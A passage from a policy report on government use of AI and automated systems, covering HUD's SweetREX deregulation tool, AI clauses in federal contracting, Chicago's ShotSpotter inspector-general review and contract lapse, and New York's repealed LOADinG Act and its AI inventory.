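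HUD later withheld more than 100 other documents. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that it did so partly by treating AI prompts and "deliberative AI input" as privileged. That privilege protects frank discussion among officials before they make a decision. An official who tries several prompts may be working through a problem similarly, so HUD's position isn't absurd. But SweetREX's prompts also contained the tests that the model applied to every regulation. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much of the model's advice reflected the law and how much reflected DOGE's instructions.

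The government has kept cutting rules, though on a much smaller scale than DOGE planned. Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* reports that the government's July 2026 agenda lists 702 deregulatory actions across all agencies, up from 482 a year earlier. One action can repeal many sections, so this count isn't directly comparable with DOGE's target of 100,000 rules. The agenda also can't show which of the 702 actions began with an AI recommendation.

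### The duty to give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency hasn't explained it properly. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had rescinded a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held that agencies need a reasoned analysis to rescind a rule, just as they do to adopt one, and faulted the agency for never considering a rule that required airbags alone.

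With SweetREX, DOGE reversed this burden inside the department. The law requires reasons for repealing a rule, but DOGE required them from anyone who wanted to keep it. Because the tool could supply a rationale for each deletion, the published repeal would still contain reasons, but officials might not have thought them through.

A court may also strike down a decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Notice & Comment argues that if a model relies on such a factor, an agency that adopts its advice does too, perhaps without knowing it. That is a real risk, but judges usually review the agency's published explanation and the evidence behind it, and avoid asking about officials' private reasoning. An agency would probably survive a challenge if it used AI to find a rule to consider repealing and then made its own sound case, but it would be vulnerable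 if it published the model's rationale unchecked and that rationale was wrong.

Challengers may not know which kind of case they have. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that agencies don't say which rules they used AI to write and that readers often can't tell (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Dooling thinks this assumption was tolerable when agencies could be trusted to control the writing of their own rules, but that AI has removed the basis for that trust.

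Ascher, who wrote about the humanities grants, proposes on Notice & Comment that people use public comments to press agencies for disclosure. A commenter could ask whether the agency used AI to select or draft a repeal, and how staff checked the result. Agencies have to respond to significant comments, so a judge could at least take an evasive answer into account.

### The case for AI in reviewing old rules

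Agencies have good reason to want help reviewing old rules, which is useful but takes a lot of staff time, according to a 2023 report for ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The report covers how AI could find outdated or redundant rules, wrong cross-references and passages that need clarifying. A tool that flags a rule for a program Congress has abolished saves people from obsolete paperwork, and an official can check the claim quickly.

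Using AI in rulemaking also has some precedent. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that agency staff had been doing so for years before DOGE arrived. *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* (Jones and Ünel) notes that agencies already hire contractors to summarize public comments.

DOGE stressed in its slides that program staff would control every decision. An official still has to approve a repeal, the public can usually comment on it and a court can overturn it. People have more protection than Michigan's claimants had, because a repeal normally goes through several people and becomes public before it takes effect.

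These checks work less well if AI also does the checking, or if agencies skip a stage. In SweetREX's planned final step, staff would have chosen which arguments to answer from the software's groupings, so a serious objection put in the wrong group could go unanswered. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses generative AI to analyze comments, and that former officials warn courts may overturn rules made with AI's help. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reports that the administration has repeatedly bypassed public comment.

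The pressure for speed extends beyond housing. Coburn (2026) reports in *Government by AI?* that the Transportation Department plans to draft safety regulations with Gemini, and that its top lawyer said "We want good enough". Good enough is a sensible standard for a first draft that experts will rework, but *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the administration is cutting the federal workforce while it pursues these ambitious plans. Skerry (2026), writing for Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. A narrower restriction would let AI look for regulations to repeal but require an official to write the reasons for each repeal. That would give up some of the promised savings, but proposing a bad repeal would once again take work.

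### Why standard contracts limit control

HUD could keep SweetREX's prompts and spreadsheets because government staff had created them. It had much less access to the underlying model. Agencies usually buy such models as commercial products, on terms close to those for any business customer.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, encourages this. Agencies buying commercial software generally accept the vendor's standard license unless it conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet their needs. They aren't supposed to demand technical information that the vendor doesn't normally give its customers. These rules save money and attract companies that would never write custom software for the government. They cause trouble when the product helps make public decisions, because agencies, unlike ordinary businesses, may have to explain their choices to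 a court.

Five kinds of contract term would give an agency back some control.

| Term | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Records | Staff can recover the prompt, output and model version behind a decision |
| Notice of changes | The agency can retest a new version before relying on it |
| Testing | The agency can run its own cases and show the results to auditors |
| Suspension | The agency can halt a use at once, without breaching the contract |
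| Exit | The agency can take its data and records elsewhere in a usable form |

Agencies can easily overlook the need for notice when a vendor updates its model. If an update came halfway through a review like HUD's, the second half of the regulations might be judged more strictly than the first, even though nobody had changed the policy.

Testing may be more useful than access to the model's inner workings, which few officials could interpret. Lawyers could give the tool 100 sections whose legal basis they had already settled and count how many it wrongly marked for deletion. They could then run the same sections with instructions that favored keeping rules. If many answers changed, the tool's output would depend more on its instructions than on the statutes. A source who spoke to FedScoop suspected that SweetREX would have this problem.

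An agency has the most leverage before it signs a contract and when the contract comes up for renewal. Renegotiating in between is harder, particularly if staff have come to depend on the product. Medicare could threaten to withhold payment from the companies in its prior-approval pilot because its agreements with them allowed it to do so.

### Memorandum M-25-22 and the draft AI clause

OMB, the White House budget office, set rules for buying AI in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House (2025) announced that April alongside the memorandum on high-impact AI. M-25-22 tells agencies to seek contract terms that protect their data, make it easier to change vendors, provide for continued testing and require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. It also bars vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. As written, these rules cover most of the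 five terms.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, thinks the government has undercut its own policy. Her *Abdicated Judgment* describes cheap, government-wide deals between the government's largest civilian buying agency and leading AI companies, on the companies' standard terms. Low introductory prices encourage agencies to build their work around a product, and the agencies may then find it hard to leave or demand better terms. A 2025 executive order also tells agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable.

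The government can insist on special contract terms when they matter enough to it. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to ensure that their language model contracts required compliance with the administration's principles on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies also had to give staff a way to report outputs that violated the principles. OMB wanted agencies to change existing contracts before extending them, when agencies have the most leverage. An agency could also ask for logs and notice of model changes at that point.

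The General Services Administration (GSA), the buying agency that Tillipman criticizes, proposed a tougher standard contract clause in March 2026. The draft would override conflicting commercial terms, stop vendors from training their models on government data and let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also require American AI systems and make contractors responsible for the companies whose models they rely on.

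Contractors objected that this was far from normal commercial practice. A small firm that resells a product built on someone else's model can't dictate terms to the model's developer, but the draft would hold it responsible if the developer broke them. Firms also complained that the comment period was short and that it is hard to establish where every component of an AI system comes from. These concerns are serious because a clause that only the largest vendors can accept would leave agencies with fewer alternatives and make it harder for them to leave a vendor. The clause's final form is unclear.

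The "any lawful purpose" term would shift control from vendors to agencies, because a company could no longer use its own policies to restrict what officials do with its product. The term wouldn't help officials find out why the product recommended one thing over another, so an agency would still need records and tests for that.

### AI in choosing contractors

Agencies have also begun using AI in awarding contracts, including to evaluate some bids. Tillipman imagines how this could lead to a case where an official with too few staff has to choose among competing proposals close to a deadline. An AI tool rates the proposals, lists their strengths and weaknesses, and recommends a winner in a fifty-page report. The official reads the report, sees no obvious mistakes, and adopts it as the agency's decision.

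In many larger competitions, the FAR requires the choice to represent the official's "independent judgment", with written reasons for any trade-offs. Paying more for a better technical proposal is a typical trade-off. (OMB formally published a rewrite of the FAR in June 2026, as OMB announced, so the numbering and wording of its provisions may differ from those in older cases.)

The requirement has always allowed the official to rely on other people's work. Courts let her adopt an evaluation team's analysis without repeating it, as long as her decision shows some independent reasoning. In *Serco, Inc. v. United States* (2008), a court criticized merely parroting the strengths and weaknesses of the proposals.

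Replacing the team with software might therefore seem like a small change. Tillipman's answer is that an official can question a human evaluator, ask what an ambiguous rating meant and send the work back. If the vendor's license keeps the tool's workings and logs secret, she may have neither the right nor the skill to do the same with software. The file may grow longer while containing less that anyone at the agency can defend. Tillipman would accept AI evaluations that:

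- give their reasons in plain language
- follow the criteria the agency announced to bidders
- link each conclusion to something in the proposal
- let evaluators question, change or reject them

A language model can already produce text that appears to meet the first three conditions. The fourth depends on the official having enough time and knowledge to disagree, which the benefits caseworkers lacked when their chatbot was wrong.

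A company that loses a competition can file a bid protest with GAO or at the Court of Federal Claims, which reviews awards under the same standard that applies to the repeal of a rule. Bidders are better placed than most people to contest a decision shaped by AI, and tenants or borrowers who lose the protection of a repealed rule have no comparable advantages. Bidders have lawyers and a contract at stake, and their lawyers can often see the agency's evaluation records under a confidentiality order. A prompt protest to GAO also normally pauses the contract while GAO decides, usually for up to 100 days, unless the agency shows that it can't wait.

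The protest decisions that Tillipman relies on involved human evaluators, so it is uncertain how much independent reasoning a judge would expect from an official who used AI. A losing bidder who doesn't know that the agency used AI can still attack a weak explanation, but she would have little reason to ask for the prompts, the model version or the time the official spent reading the report.

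## Chicago: an inspector-general review and the end of a gunshot-detection contract

From 2018 to 2024, Chicago paid a private company to listen for gunfire in 12 police districts and tell officers where to go. In August 2021 the city's inspector general found that officers who responded to alerts from the system, called ShotSpotter, rarely found evidence of a gun crime. In 2024 Mayor Brandon Johnson let the contract expire, although most of the City Council wanted to keep it. As of early December 2026, the city had not replaced the system.

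Police wanted ShotSpotter because people often don't report gunshots, which may leave a wounded person undiscovered. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) cites research from Washington, DC, in which residents called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents.

### From a loud noise to a police car

An alert normally reached the police in five steps.

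1. Sensors picked up a loud noise. Software judged whether it resembled a gunshot and worked out where it came from. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so if one sensor picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 meters closer to the first. Readings from several sensors narrow this down to one place.
2. An employee at the company's review center listened to the recording and decided whether it was gunfire. Fireworks can sound similar, and the employee was supposed to filter them out.
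3. A confirmed alert appeared on screens at the police and the city's emergency communications office, and on some officers' phones.
4. A police analyst reported the alert to the communications office, which dispatched officers. Police rules gave it the same priority as a gun crime in progress.
5. Officers searched the area for victims, evidence and suspects.

The company's reviewer made the most important judgment. Once she classified a noise as gunfire, the analyst's job was to pass on the alert, and the rules called for an immediate dispatch. In practice, the company decided when Chicago sent armed officers to a street where nobody had asked for help. It did this about 97 times a day in the period the inspector general studied.

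A 911 caller can also send police to an address, but a dispatcher can ask the caller what she saw. Officers responding to ShotSpotter had a location and a company reviewer's judgment that a sound was gunfire. After they arrived, they decided whom to question, search or arrest. The company therefore had effective authority over many dispatches but not over arrests, and police commanders could have lowered the priority of alerts at any time. ShotSpotter displaced officials' decisions less than Michigan's software did, which itself issued the fraud findings.

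But the alerts also affected what officers expected to find. In March 2021, an officer responding to an alert shot and killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo. Johnson has blamed ShotSpotter for the death, according to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*. The case can't show whether the encounter would have ended differently if the officer had been responding to a 911 call about the same noise.

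### What the inspector general found

The review covered January 1, 2020, to May 31, 2021. In that time, police responded to 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots.

| What police recorded | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| Evidence of a gun-related offense | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| At least one street stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| A stop with a pat-down | 825 | 1.6% |
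| A stop with an arrest | 244 | 0.5% |
| A stop in which officers recovered a gun | 152 | 0.3% |

Officers recorded no outcome for one alert in six. Excluding those alerts raises the share with evidence of a gun offense to 10.9%.

The 9.1% figure measures how often a dispatch produced evidence that police could use. The other alerts weren't necessarily false. Officers may find an empty street after real gunfire because the shooter has left, and a revolver doesn't drop its casings. Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021) reports the company's claim that its system was 97% accurate. Police records can't confirm that figure either, because officers would also find an empty street after a firework.

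The inspector general also found that some officers relied on ShotSpotter when there was no current alert. Investigators searched stop reports for mentions of the system and found 1,366 that didn't match any alert by number. They read a sample of 72 and found ten in which officers had cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason to stop someone or pat them down. In one case, a man swore at passing officers and had something heavy in his hoodie pocket. The officers wrote that they believed it might be a gun because of the many alerts and gang activity nearby. They searched him and found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest.

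US police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone. The Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area isn't enough on its own, but officers may take it into account. An area's alert history is a questionable measure of crime, since it includes thousands of alerts for which police never found evidence of any offense. It also depends on where the city put the sensors, because a neighborhood without them has no alert history, however much gunfire there is.

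Ten reports are too few to show how common the practice was, and the sample excluded stops that matched an alert. But the reports show that a system bought to send officers to particular incidents had also begun to influence how some officers treated people nearby. Chicago later agreed to pay $90,000 to settle a lawsuit alleging that police used alerts as a pretext for stops and searches. WTTW News reports that the city will pay another $500,000 to a man it charged with murder in 2020 on the basis of an alert.

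### How the company and the police replied

SoundThinking, as the company is now called, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and used incomplete data. Both points are fair. The inspector general had said that the records might be too poor for anyone to judge whether ShotSpotter was worth the money. But by then the city had been paying for it under this contract for three years.

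SoundThinking makes a better argument in *Gunshot Detection Alerts and Response Save Lives*. The paper reports that over the same 17 months, alerts led authorities to 1,131 scenes with at least one gunshot victim, and that nobody had called 911 about 809 of them. Only one alert in 44 led to a scene with a victim, but some of the victims at those 809 scenes might have died if police hadn't come.

The company also miscalculates the cost of each of these scenes as $3,225. It divides $11 million by 1,131, which gives about $9,700. Since $11 million was the price of one year, the correct figure for the 17 months is closer to $13,800.

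The police department defended the system too. David Brown, then its superintendent, told the City Council that gunshot detection had saved lives by helping officers find wounded people. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Chicago* cites police testimony that the system had saved 125 lives and helped officers recover 2,985 firearms. Those totals don't show how many of the victims would have received help in time without the system.

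### How the contract ended

Chicago signed the three-year, $33 million contract in August 2018 without holding its own competition. A city ordinance let it copy the terms of a contract that Louisville, Kentucky, had already awarded through a public tender.

In December 2020 the city extended the contract by two years, to August 2023. The inspector general reported eight months later, made no recommendations and had no power to reopen the decision. If the review had come out a year earlier, officials could have made better record-keeping a condition of the extension. Further extensions kept the contract running for three more years after the review.

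Johnson had promised during his campaign to cancel ShotSpotter. In February 2024 his administration said the contract would lapse on September 22, according to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. He called the system "walkie-talkies on a stick" and argued that it was unreliable, hadn't reduced gun violence, and led to overpolicing in Black and Latino neighborhoods.

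Many of those neighborhoods' representatives disagreed. The Council first voted 34 to 14 for an order calling for a Council vote before the city removed ShotSpotter from any ward, according to WTTW News' *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort*. Four days before the contract ended, the Council voted 33 to 14 to pass an ordinance allowing Police Superintendent Larry Snelling to sign a new one. Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter* reports that 14 of the city's 18 Black aldermen voted in favor.

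Johnson decided not to veto the ordinance, CBS News reported, and a veto proved unnecessary. Snelling supported ShotSpotter but didn't use his new power to defy the mayor, who had appointed him and could fire him. The alerts stopped on September 23, according to South Side Weekly.

Johnson has since overstated the inspector general's findings. In October 2026 he said that ShotSpotter didn't lead to arrests and that all the inspector general's reports had indicated it was ineffective (Hecke, 2026, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*). In the 2021 review, the inspector general counted 244 alerts where police made an arrest after a stop, and said that the available data did not clearly show the system's value.

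### The search for a replacement

The city began a formal search in February 2025 and received nine bids, including one from SoundThinking. By November, officials had scored the bids and sent a recommendation to the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts. In May 2026, she told the Council that her staff were still weighing the bids.

Roberts has to meet the city's specification for a system that covers all of Chicago and reports the position of an incident within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. WTTW News says it is unclear whether such a system exists. The money available has fallen from $9 million in the 2025 budget to $5 million in 2026. High standards could keep the city from buying another system it can't evaluate, but an administration that doesn't want a replacement could also use them to keep looking for one indefinitely.

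Council members have struggled to get explanations. The mayor's allies used a parliamentary maneuver to block a hearing in June 2026, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Council Members Demand Answers After Public Safety Hearing Blocked by Procedural Maneuver*. Nobody from the administration attended another hearing in October. Hecke (2026) reports in *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* that Roberts announced a pilot of gunshot detection and other technologies in six districts shortly before that hearing began.

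In a non-binding referendum in November, 72% of voters supported bringing back gunshot detection. On November 18, the Council voted 43 to 7 to set Roberts a 30-day deadline. *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (Lum, 2026) reports that she must award a contract by then or explain the delay, so she can comply without buying anything. She had awarded no contract by December 3, according to *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (Focal News, 2026). City officials say buying such a complex system usually takes two to three years.

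The pilot could begin in early 2027. Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reports that the pilot may include ZeroEyes, an AI system that scans security-camera footage for visible guns. Chicago could therefore end up with more automated surveillance than it had under ShotSpotter.

### Response times and shootings after the shutdown

Homicides in Chicago fell by about 29% in 2025, the first full year without the system, and by about 32% in the areas that used to have sensors. The city had its fewest homicides in 60 years. The shutdown didn't lead to the surge in killings some had feared, but the similar fall elsewhere suggests that most of the improvement had other causes.

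The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* also found that police response times to the most urgent emergencies improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors. A plausible explanation is that officers who no longer have to check thousands of alerts a month have more time for other calls. But Robert Vargas, who led the study, told a Council committee that the study wasn't meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

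SoundThinking disputes the comparison. Its *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites police data from 2019 to 2024 in which officers responded about 2.4 minutes faster to gun violence reported only by ShotSpotter than to that reported only by 911. Both findings could be correct if alerts brought officers to gunfire sooner but made people with other emergencies wait longer. Neither figure covers shootings that police never learned about, because those have no response time.

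Research that includes other cities is mixed. In Detroit, researchers found no meaningful effect on response times, according to a summary by the University of Michigan (2026). A study of Chicago and Kansas City found that ShotSpotter helped police respond faster, locate victims and recover evidence. But ShotSpotter did not deliver the promised arrests, convictions or reduction in gun violence, according to Northeastern University, where the study's first author, Eric Piza, teaches.

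The evidence most favorable to ShotSpotter concerns victims' survival. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), an article published less than two weeks before the shutdown, compares shootings near the borders between districts with and without sensors, where other conditions should be similar. An editorial carried by ArcaMax quotes the researchers as finding that victims' fatality rate was about four percentage points lower with ShotSpotter, against an overall rate of 17%. They estimated a roughly three-in-four chance that it was saving about 85 lives a year.

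Part of that difference could come from better records. If alerts led police to lightly wounded people they would otherwise have missed, the fatality rate would fall even if no lives were saved. But this would explain the whole drop only if police had found about 31 extra survivors for every 100 victims they already knew about, which seems unlikely. A three-in-four chance is weak by scientific standards, but a mayor has to decide without certainty. If the estimate was right, Chicago was paying about $130,000 for each life saved at the original contract price. The Crime Lab had helped set up the police centers that handled the alerts, so it wasn't a complete outsider.

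CWB Chicago, a crime-news site critical of the shutdown, has collected 98 cases since then in which victims in formerly covered areas seemed to wait a long time for help. Hecke reports that 61% of those victims died, compared with 21% of everyone shot in the city in 2026. These cases are troubling, but reporters are more likely to hear about a death than a minor wound, and the site gives no comparable count from before the shutdown. Type Investigations (2024) and a local newspaper found that ShotSpotter itself had failed to alert police to more than 20% of the shootings and reckless gunfire in its coverage area between January 2023 and August 2024.

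A better test would compare fatality rates on both sides of the old district borders before and after September 2024. The city could have made the evidence clearer by ending coverage in a few districts at a time, in random order. Instead, it ended coverage everywhere at once, so anything else that changed in Chicago that autumn could also explain the results.

### Seven ways to suspend a system

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter by not renewing the contract, one of several forms of procurement suspension. The table describes common US practice, but individual contracts and local laws vary.

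| Measure | Who can use it | Speed | Cost to the public body | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order | The official in charge of the contract, if its terms allow | Immediate, often for up to 90 days | The vendor can usually claim the cost of waiting | Stops, but can restart |
| Withheld payment | The office that approves invoices | From the next invoice | Low if the contract allows it; otherwise interest or damages | Usually continues |
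| Freeze on new purchases | The executive, purchasing office or legislature | Days for an order, months for a law | Delay to other projects | Existing use continues |
| Non-renewal | The agency, or a legislature that must approve renewals | Only when the contract expires | No penalty, but the agency may need a replacement | Ends on a known date |
| Termination for convenience | The official in charge of the contract | Days or weeks | Payment for work done and some closing costs | Ends early |
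| Termination for default | The same official, with proof of a breach | Often after a warning and time to fix the fault | The agency may recover its losses, or face a lawsuit | Ends, sometimes abruptly |
| Exclusion of a vendor | A designated official, after notice and a chance to reply | Often months, though a temporary ban can be immediate | Fewer bidders | Existing contracts often continue |

Non-renewal suited Johnson because he didn't have to prove anything. An agency that terminates for convenience doesn't have to show fault either, but it normally pays some of the vendor's costs. Both options let an official act on doubts that wouldn't persuade a judge, but they also let an official drop a useful system for political reasons without publishing any evidence.

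Termination for default would have required much more. Type Investigations reports that Chicago's contract obliged ShotSpotter to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire, excluding guns with silencers and those of .25 caliber or smaller. To prove a breach, the city would have had to show that enough of the missed shootings took place outdoors with guns the contract covered, even though missing more than 20% of shootings appears to break the requirement. If a court later finds that an agency wrongly claimed default, it may treat the termination as one for convenience and make the agency pay accordingly.

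Withholding payment is a milder response to the same problem, and Medicare threatened to do it when its AI contractors missed deadlines. It works best if the contract sets a target that the agency can measure for itself. Chicago had a 90% target, but to enforce it, the city had to count the shootings that ShotSpotter missed. It is unclear whether the city ever penalized the company for them.

A stop-work order is useful when officials suspect a fault and need time to test for it. An agency can also negotiate a contractual right to suspend one use of a product while keeping the rest. A freeze on new purchases protects people whom the system doesn't yet affect. Chicago didn't exclude SoundThinking from future contracts and let it bid again. Exclusion is meant for vendors that have behaved dishonestly or performed badly enough to put future contracts at risk, so it would be an odd response to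 a product that merely turned out to be of little use.

Most of these powers belong to the executive. An inspector general has none of them, and legislators usually have to act through budgets or laws. Those were little help to Chicago's Council when it wanted to keep the gunshot-detection system and Mayor Johnson wanted to end it. Johnson could end the service by doing nothing, but restoring it required officials to write a specification, judge bids and sign a contract. Aldermen could set money aside for that, but they couldn't sign the contract themselves.

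An agency also needs another way to provide the service. Chicago could switch off ShotSpotter overnight because residents could still call 911. A benefits office that has replaced its caseworkers with software has no such backup, and a sudden halt could leave people without payments. Even 911 may not have been a complete substitute. After St. Louis installed sensors, calls reporting gunfire fell by about 30%, according to a study that the Chicago Office of Inspector General cites. If Chicagoans had also stopped calling because they expected the sensors to detect gunfire, the city needed to tell them to start again.

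Alderwoman Gutierrez asked at a 2026 hearing why the city hadn't begun looking for a replacement before it switched off the old system, Southwest Regional Publishing (2026) reported. Roberts replied that work on a request for information had started in September 2024, the month the alerts stopped. Detroit's police have also sought bids for gunshot detection, and SoundThinking is competing for the work, according to Warren's *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*. But Detroit's city council renewed the existing ShotSpotter contract by five votes to four in June 2026, for about $2.1 million, WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026) reports.

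## New York State: notice to the legislature, public inventories and limits on new uses

On December 21, 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring New York state agencies to test each automated decision system and send the results to legislative leaders at least 30 days before using it. Agencies would also have had to stop using any system that produced biased outcomes. Eight weeks later, Hochul signed an amendment that repealed all of these requirements. The legislature passed them again in 2025 and extended them to local government. Hochul signed that act in December and its repeal in February 2026, so no agency ever had to comply.

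New York still requires a yearly public inventory of AI systems. The first inventory listed only 19 systems and left out several that were already publicly known.

### What the original act would have required

The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, whether it uses machine learning or fixed rules. It applied to state agencies and public authorities but not to the legislature, the courts or local governments. It exempted spreadsheets, spellcheckers and similar office tools.

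Including software that only supports a decision closed a loophole. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones.

An agency could not use or buy such a system to deliver state benefits, or for anything else that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, without continuing human review. Reviewers had to be trained, understand the system's limitations and have authority to approve, deny or change its decisions. But the act didn't specify how much time or evidence they needed, so an official with 48 seconds for each file could have met the definition. It also didn't require agencies to measure how many errors reviewers caught.

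Before using a system, an agency also had to complete an impact assessment covering:

- the system's objectives and how well it could achieve them
- the algorithms and training data behind it
- tests for accuracy, fairness and discrimination
- risks to privacy, security, and public health or safety
- foreseeable misuse
- the personal data it needed, and how people would learn that the agency was using it on them

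At least one official responsible for human review had to sign the assessment. The agency had to repeat it every two years and before any change that might alter the system's results. The agency also had to send each assessment to the governor, the Senate's temporary president and the Assembly's speaker at least 30 days before putting the system into use.

The agency then had to publish the assessment on its website, but it could redact details to protect privacy, public safety or its computer systems. It could also redact information about systems that detect fraud, if it explained how it made that decision. The public might therefore have learned little about software like Michigan's, although the legislative leaders would still have received the assessment.

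If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. This was a strong remedy, but it didn't apply to a system that made mistakes equally often for every group. It also depended on an assessment that the agency carried out or commissioned. The act set no penalties, named no outside enforcer and gave the legislative leaders no power to delay a system.

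### Two acts and two repeals

Governors of New York often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports that Hochul signed the first set of amendments on February 14, 2025. The second act became law on December 19, 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599*, and its amendments followed on February 13, 2026.

| Duty | December 2024 act | After February 2025 | December 2025 act | After February 2026 |
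|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Required | Repealed | Mentioned, but not clearly required | Repealed |
| Impact assessment and 30 days' notice | State agencies | Repealed | State and local agencies | Repealed |
| Duty to stop a biased system | State agencies | Repealed | State and local agencies | Repealed |
| Public lists | Assessments on agency websites | State AI inventory; state agencies' employment tools | Assessments and lists of tools, state and local | State AI inventory; employment tools, with a weaker duty for local bodies |

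The entry on human review in the second act reflects a drafting problem. The act's text (New York State Assembly, 2025) required agencies to assess tools permitted "with continued and operational meaningful human review" under an earlier section. But that section only required agencies to publish lists of tools, so an agency could have argued that the act did not make human review compulsory.

The latest amendments (New York State Senate, 2026) require counties, cities and school districts to list the software they use in decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal, but only "to the extent feasible". This requirement does not cover software used to decide whether residents receive benefits.

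Critics of the original act thought it would stop agencies from using helpful software. Law360's *NY AI Regulation Bill May Impede Tax Dept. Operations* (2024) reports that former employees of the state tax department warned that the act would cover automated checks on the millions of tax returns the department handles each year. Their concern was reasonable, because these checks can spare honest taxpayers an audit as well as catch cheats.

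The Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank, called the act a Christmas present for public employee unions because it barred agencies from using automated systems to displace workers or take over their existing duties. Those job protections survived both rounds of amendments, but New York repealed the safeguards for people subject to the systems' decisions. The job protections expire on July 1, 2028.

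The amendments also narrowed the range of systems that agencies must disclose. The first amendment created an inventory that excludes "basic calculations, basic automation" and rule-based programs whose predefined triggers set off predetermined actions (New York State Senate, 2025). The original act had expressly included predefined rules. An agency in New York could therefore argue that systems like Michigan's fraud software and Australia's Robodebt don't belong in the inventory.

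### What the first inventory left out

New York's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) collects entries from state agencies, publishes them each December 30 and sends a copy to the governor and legislative leaders. The *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) lists each system's agency, vendor, product, main AI capability and purpose, but not its error rates or how often staff overrule it.

Only 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies appeared in the first inventory, in December 2025. They listed 19 systems, from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found several gaps:

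- The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud.
- The State Police did not appear at all, although state contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats.
- The child welfare agency was missing, although it had publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers.
- At least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots that were not in the inventory.

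State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli had publicly mentioned the facial recognition in a newspaper article seven months earlier, according to NYPPL's *New York State needs better oversight of government Artificial Intelligence [AI] systems* (2025).

Some omissions may have been lawful, because ITS can withhold entries for security reasons or under the state's public-records law. ITS director Dru Rai told legislators in February 2026 that the list seemed too short but he wasn't sure why. ITS also warned that it had not independently validated the entries. Without knowing how many systems ITS withheld, outsiders can't tell whether entries are missing because ITS was justified in withholding them or because agencies never replied.

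New York's criminal justice agency pays for local police technology, including license-plate readers and gunshot detection, but it told Zou that it doesn't track how grant recipients use AI. State money could therefore pay for a system like Chicago's that never appears in the state inventory, even if state agencies improved their reporting.

The inventory did give legislators something to ask about, including Eightfold, a hiring platform that the Labor Department uses to match job seekers with vacancies. The platform's maker faces a lawsuit over its screening practices. When Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who wrote the LOADinG Act, questioned Rai about the risks, he replied that the Labor Department was "responsible for taking the risk". The department says it completed a risk assessment. In June 2026, ITS stopped requiring certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to carry out such assessments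 jointly with ITS.

There is no public sign that any New York agency changed or stopped a system in 2025 or 2026 because of the LOADinG Act or the inventory. ITS says it has since given agencies more training and documentation. The second inventory, due on December 30, 2026, will show whether that helped.

### The State Comptroller's audits

DiNapoli's office audits state agencies and, like most inspectors general, can recommend changes but cannot order them. In April 2025 it reported on AI at four agencies and found "no inventory of what AI the state is using" (NYPPL, 2025). Government Technology reports that the state's AI policy had only two sentences on managing bias, and that the four agencies had no formal requirements for human oversight.

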